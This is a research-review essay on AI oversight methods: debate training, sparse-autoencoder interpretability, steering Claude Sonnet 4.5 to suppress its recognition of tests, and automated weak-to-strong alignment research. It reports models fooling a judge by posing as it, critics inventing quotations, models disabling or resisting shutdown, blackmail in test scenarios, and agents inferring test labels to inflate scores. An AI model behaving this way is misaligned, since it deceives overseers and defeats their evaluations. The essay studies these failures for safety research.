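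Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge by inserting remarks in which it posed as the judge or as a critic. By 60% of the way through training, it did so in almost every solution, and the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell. With a critic trained alongside it, the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and then remained stable. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because on a task without known answers nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

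The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing at great length, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think that debate training leads to hacking the judge by default unless developers restrict the players. When the judge was deliberately weakened, the critic invented quotations from the solution, although letting the solver reply partly made up for the judge's weakness. A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in 2026 also improved accuracy, but the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections.

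In another test, the researchers rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the truth. The critic improved slowly, even though a critic trained only to classify solutions learned to classify them accurately. The judge seems to have been the main limit, and a better critic can't entirely remove that limit.

### How oversight changes with the gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels (2025) tried to predict how often a weaker system can successfully oversee a stronger one. The method uses Elo ratings, which chess players use to estimate the chance of winning from a difference in points. Engels measured how ratings in four oversight games (debate, the party game Mafia, finding hidden flaws in code, and a wargame) depend on a model's general ability. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate of the four for a given gap in ability, but all the rates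 fell as the overseen system became stronger.

Engels also analysed nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Suppose, with invented figures, that oversight works 90% of the time across one step in ability and 60% of the time when a model directly checks one three steps above it. A chain of three single steps would work 0.9³ of the time, or about 73%, so it would be better than the direct check. If each single step worked only 80% of the time, the chain would work about 51% of the time and the direct check would be better. Adding more levels therefore helps only if each one is very reliable.

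### Knowing more and thinking better

The value of many of these experiments depends on whether judges who lack information are a good model of judges who lack ability, and in some respects they are. A person who supervises a coding agent may be able to understand every line of a program but have no time to read them all. The agent knows more about the program, and a critic that points to the faulty line gives the person the information they need. Experiments that hide a text from the judge closely match this situation.

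The experiments also make the judge's task easier than it may be in future oversight. The pixels shown to the judge were always accurate, and in the 2024 experiments a program verified that each quotation came from the text. The honest debater could often win by finding the right passage. In a dispute over whether a complicated plan is safe, there may be no such passage, and the judge may not understand the evidence even if they can see it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found weak results when no text was hidden from the judge, which suggests that part of the earlier benefit came from finding evidence, and much less from better reasoning by the judge.

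Using a weaker model as the judge better approximates a gap in ability, but the gaps so far have often been small. In the 2026 training experiment, the judge could solve 66.7% of the problems by itself, and the model it supervised reached 74.7%. The two models also had similar designs and training, unlike a person and a superhuman AI. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that developers may well use each generation of models to judge the next, and their experiment is quite realistic for that use.

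In the physics debates of 2020, the debaters understood physics much better than the judges did, and obfuscated arguments appeared in practice. Experiments that hide a text from the judge are unlikely to reveal this problem, because the honest debater can usually find the passage that exposes a lie. Success in hidden-text experiments is therefore good evidence that debate can help people supervise systems that have read more than they have, but only weak evidence that it can help them supervise systems whose reasoning they can't follow.

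## Interpretability: sparse autoencoders and the turn to practical tasks

Interpretability researchers examine a model's internal calculations, which the judge of a debate doesn't see. They might find signs of deception there that no opponent in the debate could point to. In 2023 and 2024, much of the field worked on one method, the sparse autoencoder, and had a clear score to improve, but in 2025 one of the leading teams concluded that it had learned very little from that score.

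### Why single neurons are hard to read

The ambitious goal is to reverse-engineer a network, which means using its weights to explain how it works in terms a person can follow. Programmers sometimes do the same with software when they have only the compiled version. A natural first step is to find out which concepts the network uses.

For every token (a word or piece of a word), each layer of a language model passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next layer. A typical number is hard to interpret because it responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents each concept as a direction, meaning a particular combination of all the numbers. Because the directions can overlap, the network can store more concepts than it has numbers.

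A layer with only two activations could represent three concepts by using three directions 120 degrees apart, such as (1, 0) for cats, (−0.5, 0.87) for law and (−0.5, −0.87) for rain. A concept's reading is the sum of each activation times the matching number in its direction, or zero if that sum is negative. For a text about cats alone, the activations are (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for cats and 0 for the other two. If cats and law occur together, both readings are about 0.5. If all three concepts occur together, they cancel out and every reading is zero.

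The scheme therefore works as long as few concepts occur together. It also makes individual numbers misleading, because the first of the two numbers changes with all three concepts.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train to find such directions without specifying them in advance. Its first half, the encoder, turns the activations x into a much longer list f. The entries of f are called latents, and f is a sparse code because nearly all of them are zero for any one token. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activations from the code:

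f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and each column of V is the direction that belongs to one latent. Training adjusts W, b, V and c to make this loss as small as possible:

|x − x̂|² + λ × (number of non-zero latents in f)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Some versions penalise the sum of the latents instead of the number that are active.

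In the example with two numbers, an SAE with latents for cats, law and rain can rebuild the activations for law perfectly with one active latent. An SAE that copied the two numbers separately would also rebuild them perfectly, but with two active latents. If λ is 0.1, the losses are 0.1 and 0.2, so training favours the first SAE. But the penalty can remove information. If a faint trace of law adds a change of length 0.2 to the activations, leaving it out raises the error by 0.04 and lowers the penalty by 0.1. Training then favours dropping the trace, even if it is what the researchers were looking for.

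Once the SAE is trained, researchers read the texts on which a latent is active and try to say what it represents.

### Why the method looked tractable

By most of the usual criteria, SAE research was very tractable. Researchers could start with known methods and openly available models, and they could compare each experiment with earlier work by its reconstruction error and number of active latents. New designs kept lowering the error for a given number of active latents. The method also kept working on the largest models, though there had been serious doubt that it would.

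Researchers had no list of the concepts a language model uses, so they couldn't check whether an SAE had found them. Lower error was better, but nobody knew how low it had to be for the result to be useful.

The scores could also improve for the wrong reasons. The sparsity penalty depends only on how often latents are active on average, so two latents active on 19% and 1% of tokens get the same total penalty as two that are each active on 10%. Google DeepMind's team found that some latents in its SAEs were active on more than 10% of tokens, and that these often seemed to have no clear meaning.

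Measures of how easily people or models can explain the latents have a similar weakness. For example, an SAE for a layer with 4,000 numbers could have 100,000 latents, of which 96,000 each respond to one particular pair of words and 4,000 copy the layer. The average latent would look very easy to explain, yet almost all the information would pass through latents that nobody understands.

### The test on harmful requests

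In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported testing whether SAEs made it easier to recognise when a user wants help with something harmful. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with something as hard as detecting deception, they should already help with some ordinary task.

The team compared two kinds of detector on Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters. One was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations. The other, an SAE probe, did the same kind of calculation on one or a few SAE latents. The team expected the linear probe to do better on familiar prompts and the SAE probe to do better on unfamiliar ones, because a detector that uses only a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

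The training set had 4,046 prompts, including harmful requests with jailbreaks added and harmless prompts that only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and ways of making harmless prompts look harmful that neither detector had seen in training.

The prediction was wrong. Probes on a single latent couldn't even fit the training data. Probes on about twenty latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

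The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, to see whether the reconstruction kept the information. The table shows the ordinary linear probe's score and how much the score dropped when the reconstruction was used instead. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

| | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Unfamiliar prompts |
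|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Loss when using the original SAE's reconstruction | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Loss when using the further-trained SAE's reconstruction | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

A probe that uses the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction loses negligible accuracy on familiar prompts, but on unfamiliar ones it goes from misranking about one pair in a thousand to about one in twenty. The reconstruction had dropped information the probe needed, and testing on familiar data alone would not have revealed this.

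The SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the training data. In an early version, only the harmless prompts included questions, so a detector could have scored well by looking for question marks. The team noticed this when one of the latents that best separated the two groups turned out to respond to question marks. It then cleaned the data, which also helped the linear probe, so the comparison was somewhat unfair to SAEs.

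### What the failed prediction showed

Smith and colleagues were unsure how much to conclude from their result. A practical task can show that a method doesn't help without showing why. The SAEs may have been poor, or "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE might lose to a linear probe.

The DeepMind team gave its negative results more weight because others were getting similar ones. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) looked for an advantage in difficult conditions, including scarce data and wrong labels. SAEs sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. Simple methods could also find accidental patterns in data, the one use where SAEs had helped the DeepMind team. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni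 and Engels report that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong alternative, and conclude that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness.

Google DeepMind's team decided to put less effort into improving SAEs, mainly because it thought a method with so much research behind it should have had more clear successes. It also thought the field as a whole had invested too much in them. This judgement was about the value of further work, so SAEs could still be useful, and the team kept them as a tool, especially for exploring unexplained behaviour.

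### Goals, proxy tasks and a two-week limit

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explained the interpretability team's wider change of direction. The team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its own goal because progress had been disappointing and several obstacles remained. One obstacle is that when researchers disable part of a network, other parts often compensate, so the results are misleading about what the disabled part was doing. Meanwhile, models had begun to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as cheating and recognising when they are being tested.

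The team now recommends that researchers start by stating a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, which it calls a North Star, and then choose a proxy task for that goal on a current model. It advises trying the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing more complicated ones only if those fail.

The team limits open-ended exploration, ideally to two weeks. By then, researchers should have found an objective task on which their insight makes a difference. If they haven't, they may extend the limit once.

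The team judges a proxy task by asking whether success at it would make them believe they were closer to their research goal. Reconstruction error fails this test, because halving it would give researchers little reason to think that deception had become easier to detect. A better candidate is a game in which one group trains a model to have a hidden goal and another group tries to discover it. Success would be some evidence that people can discover a model's goals.

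The team acknowledges that even that game has a weakness. The second group had access to the training data, a small part of which was obviously suspicious, so a good search of the documents could reveal much of the answer. Nobody is likely to find such documents for a model that developed a hidden goal by accident.

One of the team's projects shows the appeal of simple methods. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems, which looked like self-preservation. Researchers read its written reasoning and found that the model seemed confused about which of two instructions had priority. When the researchers stated clearly in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so the team saw no need to study its activations. But another group later found that some OpenAI coding models still occasionally resisted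 shutdown with the clearer prompt, so the explanation doesn't cover every model.

Respondents to the 2025 survey also rated testing and applying interpretability methods as more tractable than analysing features and circuits.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

The main example in Google DeepMind's post is an audit at Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran it through invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, for instance by deleting audit records that incriminate it. The model never misbehaved, but it often wrote that the situation looked like a test, so it may have behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested.

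Anthropic's researchers used steering to try to suppress the model's recognition that a scenario was fictional or a test. They found directions in the activations that seemed to represent these concepts and subtracted them while the model was working. According to Google DeepMind, this revealed misalignment in roughly 8% of cases. The DeepMind team considers this a success for practical interpretability because people who knew how to manipulate activations repaired an important test that had stopped working.

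Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the report published with the model, confirms the basic finding but supports a more cautious conclusion. The researchers tried fourteen directions. Ten were SAE latents, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts, for example by subtracting the activations for a prompt about a real scenario from those for a prompt about a fictional one. All fourteen made the model mention testing less often. Most directions produced misbehaviour rates of 1–5% or none, and the highest rate was 8–9%. The 8% is the largest of many results, and doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave if it believed the scenarios were real.

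Results also varied between tests:

| Test | Runs in which the model mentioned testing | Misbehaviour without steering | Misbehaviour with steering | Misbehaviour of the older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting scenarios (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

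The second row is the most informative, because the model recognised this test every time, yet steering uncovered misbehaviour in only one or a few of the 50 runs, far below the older model's rate. Either most of the improvement was real or steering only partly suppressed the model's recognition of the test. On the first test, the gap between the two models is too small to be reliable. If the 100 prompts are a random sample of such scenarios, an observed rate of 8% is consistent with a true rate of about 4% to 15%.

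Anthropic concludes that the model behaves well partly because it recognises tests. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model for deception, could not rule out that this recognition helped to explain the low deception rates (Fortune, 2025).

Anthropic's researchers checked whether any disturbance of the same size would cause misbehaviour. Subtracting ten randomly chosen latents caused none, so the size of the disturbance alone is unlikely to explain the misbehaviour. They couldn't fully rule out that the directions they suppressed also contained something about ethical behaviour, or that steering had impaired the model's reasoning.

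Google DeepMind also uses the example to argue for simple methods, because the best direction came from a single pair of prompts and SAEs did no better. However, the evidence seems to show that the two approaches did about equally well. In longer simulated conversations, at least two directions increased several kinds of bad behaviour, and one of them was an SAE latent. SAEs had also helped show which concepts became more active on such tests during training. Equal performance is still a poor result for SAEs, because they take much more work than subtracting one sentence's activations from another's.

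### A result that researchers should not optimise

Proxy tasks are vulnerable to Goodhart's law. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that could get a perfect score by flagging models that write that they are about to lie, but would miss every model that doesn't write down its plan. The team tells researchers to keep looking for ways that success on a task could fail to reflect progress toward the goal, and to change the task when that happens.

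The Sonnet experiment shows how easily this can happen. Its striking result was an increase in misbehaviour, but a researcher who searched for the directions that increased misbehaviour most would eventually find some that make a model behave badly whether or not it suspects a test. Anthropic's researchers came fairly close to doing this, because they adjusted the steering strength by hand to get the largest visible effects without making the output incoherent.

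Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the work, thinks researchers should try to suppress the model's recognition of tests and treat its rate of misbehaviour as an independent result. He thinks it would be wrong to optimise for misbehaviour. Even suppressing recognition is not enough to identify the right direction, since several directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading to blackmail.

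Lindsey works more loosely than Google DeepMind recommends. His team picks an interesting question, tries many tools and follows whatever looks promising. He finds objective tasks useful for checking a final result but not much help before that. The Sonnet work is the leading example of the value of proxy tasks, but it began without one, when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use.

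In another project, researchers under Lindsey's supervision asked what a model's "assistant" character consists of. They spent a month or two without a clear aim before finding a direction that seemed to represent this character, which later suggested practical tests against jailbreaks. A two-week limit with one extension might have ended the project before they found it. Google DeepMind replies that Lindsey's team has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where many discoveries are easy to make. If so, the advice is mainly for people without those advantages.

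A reader of the post raised a different problem with using today's models as proxies. A simple way to extract a secret is to write the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let the model continue. This works surprisingly well now, but a more capable model may notice the trick. The reader would therefore test methods on models deliberately taught about the trick. Google DeepMind prefers natural behaviour where it exists, because specially trained models can have odd features. Both choices depend on a guess about future systems.

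### Discoveries without a plan

Another comment under the post objects to this reasoning, arguing that researchers who ask in advance how their work will make AI safe, and want it to produce useful results within ten years, may avoid the questions that lead to major discoveries. It cites Newton and Darwin, who could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them.

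The argument is right about how hard such predictions are, but its examples are people who succeeded. Many others must have followed their curiosity and found nothing, and a funder has to choose before knowing which group a researcher belongs to. Another reader replied that most progress comes from modest improvements.

The Google DeepMind team claims that interpretability already has too much undirected work, since researchers enjoy it most. If so, one more person would do more good on a practical task. The team still says that ambitious work should continue, and it accepts that undirected work may produce the most important insights. Its members disagree about how much undirected work there should be.

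### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the original goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares practical methods to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, where many wrong assumptions become obvious at once. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail on a new kind of system.

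Gao argues that ambitious work does get feedback. Researchers who claim to have found the circuit, or set of parts, that a model uses for a task can replace the activity of every other part with its average value and check whether the model still does the task. According to Gao, the circuits that pass this kind of test have become much simpler. A 2022 circuit for a simple behaviour involved more than two dozen components called attention heads, each with 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500 channels. His team can now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

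However, Gao's team trained new models to have simple circuits, whereas the 2022 work explained an existing model. Gao expects the techniques to extend to existing models, but this has not yet been shown. He next aims to produce a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series, from 2018.

Gao also says that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures anyone has devised. He sees this as room for progress. He wants the field to give more credit for rigour, because results that pass a stricter test may look no more impressive than earlier ones. But researchers can't compare methods using a measure on which they all score zero, so they have to use less strict ones. This makes it hard to estimate how much progress another year of work would bring.

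A critic replied that full understanding is probably impossible, because a large model contains far more detail than a person could hold in mind. Studying only the parts relevant to one question would still require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer. If Gao would accept a well-supported explanation instead of a complete one, the critic saw little difference between his aim and the practical approach.

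### A workspace inside Claude

In July 2026 Anthropic published a result that both sides can cite as support. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models have anything like the shared "workspace" that one neuroscience theory describes in the brain. According to that theory, the brain does most of its work in separate unconscious processes, and a thought becomes conscious when it enters a small workspace that many of them can use.

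Their method, the Jacobian lens, looks for activity that makes a model more likely to say a particular word later. For each layer they calculate

J = average of ∂(final activations) ÷ ∂(this layer's activations)

The Jacobian, J, measures how a tiny change in the layer would alter the model's final activations, for both the current token and later ones. The researchers average it over 1,000 prompts to capture a direction's general effect rather than its role in one text. They then multiply a layer's activations by J and convert the result into word scores, as the model normally does at its last layer, to get a ranked list of words. They call the activity behind these words the J-space.

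Anthropic's shorter account, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes tests of whether the model uses this activity. In one, researchers asked the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the lens although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced its pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another test, replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about capital, language, continent and currency in the same way.

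Removing the most active J-space patterns reduced the model's success at multi-step reasoning almost to zero, but the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts.

The researchers then returned to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one test, the model works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Unlike some earlier models, Sonnet 4.5 never threatened blackmail. But "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before it had written anything. When the researchers turned off patterns of this kind, the model threatened blackmail in some runs. This agrees with the earlier steering result, though Anthropic's summary gives no rate to compare with the 8%.

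In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, outside neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several close similarities to the human workspace. Gurnee and colleagues note that the basic lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and that its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the model. They also note that some features of the brain's workspace have no clear counterpart in a language model.

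This is good evidence for the commenter who defended curiosity, because a broad scientific question led to a new tool for safety audits. It is weaker evidence for complete reverse-engineering, because the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the model's activity and the researchers did not need to explain the rest. They also tested their ideas by predicting how the model's answers would change, which is what Google DeepMind asks of exploratory projects. Lindsey was one of the paper's main contributors, so the result doesn't show that the same freedom would work as well for a typical team.

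### How the predictions had fared by October 2026

Google DeepMind's pessimism about SAEs has held up well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a test on artificial data, where the researchers knew the true features because they had created them. Three of four leading designs found only 7–9% of the features, even though they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. Artificial data may differ from a language model's activations, but this is direct evidence that an SAE can reconstruct data fairly well without finding the right features.

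The team had also written that it was sure there was a better method than steering for suppressing a model's recognition of tests, but it couldn't think of one it expected to work better. It saw no way to find better methods except by repeated work on proxy tasks. The Jacobian lens came from a different kind of research and is a new way to attempt the same task, but nobody has yet shown that it works better than steering.

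It is too early to judge Gao's forecast, because he set no date for an interpretable GPT-1 and was proposing a programme that would take years.

The practical problem has meanwhile grown. According to a passage quoted by Willison, Anthropic chose not to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from its blackmail and similar scenarios because the model so often recognised them as tests. In its 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that the model mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its activations largely distinguished tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour have so far been modest.

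Google DeepMind valued the Sonnet 4.5 experiment as a proxy for controlling this recognition in more capable models. Some of those models now exist, so developers can check how good the proxy was by repeating the experiment on each new model, as Anthropic has done with at least one later Claude model.

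## Weak-to-strong training and alignment research done by AI

A task with an automatic score gives both researchers and AI systems fast feedback. With that feedback, an AI agent can propose ideas, test them and keep the best ones without waiting for a person to evaluate them. In weak-to-strong training, for example, researchers designed the score for their own experiments, and AI agents later used it to outperform the researchers.

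### A weak model as the teacher

Developers align language models partly by training them on people's judgements of their answers, which may stop working once people can't judge the work. To study this without a superhuman model, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the person with a small model:

1. Train a weak model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. Some of its labels will be wrong.
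2. Train a much stronger model, the student, on the weak model's labels.
3. Train another copy of the strong model on correct labels, to see how well it could do with a perfect teacher. This is the ceiling.

Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak) ÷ (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%. The gap between the weak model and the ceiling model is 20 points, and the student recovers 15 of them, so the PGR is 0.75. A student that copied the weak model perfectly, mistakes included, would also be right 60% of the time and have a PGR of zero.

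The student can outperform its teacher if it already understands the task and needs the labels only to identify which task is meant. For example, a model that can write complicated code can probably tell to some extent whether the code does what the user asked.

Burns and colleagues tested this with models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. The last row covers reward models, which predict which of several answers a person would prefer. Developers use these models to train chatbots.

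| Task | PGR with ordinary training on weak labels | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets (ethics, common sense, sentiment and others) | Often above 50% for the largest students; about 25% with the weakest teacher | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers: nearly 80% with the weakest teacher |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers; sometimes above 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than its teacher |
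| Reward model for ChatGPT | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | First training the student on the conversations without any ratings: 10 to 20 points more |

The students nearly always did better than their teachers, which was not obvious in advance. But the results were worst for reward modeling, the task closest to how developers align chatbots, and no single method improved results on all three kinds of task. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary human feedback would probably not be enough for superhuman models. They also called the problem of improving weak-to-strong generalization "tractable", meaning that simple methods had raised the score.

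### Doubts about the analogy

Burns and colleagues said their experiments might be easier than the real problem, partly because a future model will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, having learned from human writing. It could learn to give the answer its human supervisor would give, like the human simulator in the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The students in the experiments had no such practice at predicting a small model's mistakes. Larger students copied fewer of those mistakes than smaller ones did, but this is encouraging only if human mistakes are as hard to copy.

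The other reason is that GPT-4's original training data probably included human discussions of similar tasks. A superhuman model's most important knowledge may not appear in any human text, and could be harder to draw out. Burns and colleagues ran a small test on an image model whose original training used no labels. It still did much better than the weak classifier that supervised it.

Calculating the score also requires correct labels, which nobody would have for a task that people can't judge. As with debate training, developers would need these labels to know when to stop. On the language tasks, stopping each student when it performed best, before it learned more of its teacher's mistakes, would have raised the PGR by 15 points. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory, warning against training too long on weak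 labels. Its bounds on the student's error depend on how accurate the weak model is and how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

### OpenAI's plan to automate the research

The weak-to-strong experiments were part of a larger plan. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team had 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then and four years to solve the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the plan was to build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then use it to solve the rest of the problem.

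The plan assumed that people can check alignment research more easily than they can produce it. Much intellectual work is like this. A mathematician can follow a proof she would never have found, and an engineer can measure whether a new design is faster without knowing how to invent one. If alignment research is similar, people could supervise AI systems that are more capable researchers than they are, at least for a while.

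Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team before it could test this. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, another member of the 2023 project, returned to weak-to-strong training with much more capable AI agents.

### Agents that work on the weak-to-strong score

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The weak teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred, which was similar to the task on which the 2023 methods had done worst.

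Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents started with the code for these methods and could propose ideas, train models, submit predictions for scoring and read one another's findings. They reached 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, which Anthropic says cost about $18,000.

A PGR of 0.97 would mean the problem was almost solved, but the agents' methods did less well in other tests. Wen and colleagues applied two of them to mathematics and programming tasks. One worked on both, and the other only on mathematics. They then tried a third method in Anthropic's production training system, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the student. This method estimates how reliable each weak label is and combines it with the strong model's own predictions. It had recovered 78% of the gap in the small experiment, but in production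 it improved the result by only half a point, which could have been chance.

Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out the larger model's opinions badly, so one failed trial doesn't rule out the method. The trial still shows how much a score can rise without a comparable practical gain. The score was also somewhat inflated, because the agents could submit unlimited predictions and some agents used the results to work out test labels.

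### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, extended the approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, making up facts, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks. For each kind, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each method had about half an hour of training on one chip, and each search for a method lasted up to 48 hours.

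Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the training covered:

share closed = (new result − old result) ÷ (1 − old result)

If a model gave honest answers 40% of the time before training and 70% afterwards, the method closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of the product of the shares. Shares of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.47 but a geometric mean of only 0.34. A method scored zero unless it improved results on every benchmark.

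Other rules prevented shortcuts. The agents could not see the test questions or have a stronger model write the training data. A method was disqualified if it clearly lowered the model's results in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. A separate copy of Claude read each method's code before it could run.

The searches found methods that closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Anthropic. Chen and colleagues then tested whether the gains carried over:

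- **A benchmark the agents never saw.** The top method for each failure did better than the untrained model in all ten cases. That is a modest standard, since any improvement at all would meet it.
- **Conversations with an AI auditor.** A tool called Petri invents situations that tempt a model to misbehave, and continues them over several turns. The trained models did better for almost every failure and length of conversation. This is the best evidence of the three, because the team did not use Petri to choose these methods.
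- **Larger models.** The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the ones in the search.

When the agents worked on a single benchmark instead of several, the gains did not carry over. Anyone using such agents will therefore need several good measures of a problem, which few alignment problems have.

The agents mostly refined published methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals were to train the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on earlier work. In a single trial, removing the agents' literature survey lowered the share of the gap they closed from 29% to 21%. Their success therefore seems to depend partly on years of human research into the same failures.

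A further experiment came closer to the Superalignment plan, in which a weaker AI would help align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. In this experiment, though, Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score itself. The released model's training had to cover much more than these ten failures, and the early version had already received some alignment training. Nobody checked whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

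### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, from 28 safety researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and on average their search passed it after 6.4 hours.

Anthropic says it does not treat this as a direct comparison because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents saw a score after every attempt. The geometric mean made this difference more important, because someone whose idea improved three benchmarks and slightly worsened a fourth got zero, even though seeing the results once might have been enough to fix it. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability.

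The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts. If, hypothetically, random variation typically moved a score by three points and all 150 methods were equally good, the luckiest would still score about eight points above its true value. The team ran each human idea three times, so luck could inflate those scores much less.

The size of the agents' lead also depends on whether they are compared with the average human proposal or the best one. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six researchers closed 20% on average. But Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

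The result is still important. The researchers cost $150 an hour and the agents about $4, not counting the chips, so trying 150 ideas is now realistic when it used to be far too expensive. Chen and colleagues conclude that people should build the benchmarks, let agents find promising methods and then refine them.

It is less clear whether people should also tell the agents which ideas to pursue. In the April experiment, giving each of the nine agents a different broad direction led to faster progress and a higher final score, because agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few ideas. In August, agents that started from a researcher's specific idea did about as well as those that chose their own.

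### Questions without a score

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had no benchmark to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave it the central questions of two then-unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question was about the characters a language model can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for.

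The agents had six days and $3,000 for each paper, plus a separate budget for chips. Researchers from the original teams graded the results on a scale from 1 to 6, giving one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled those of the original researchers. But they dropped those hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data and settled for a less interesting question. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to an approach after five.

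The agents could request reviews from other AI systems, and these reviews raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding qualifications to the text instead of starting again, although both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that current models may be better at judging research than at producing it. They can't confirm this, because a reviewer that rejects every paper would also have been right about these two.

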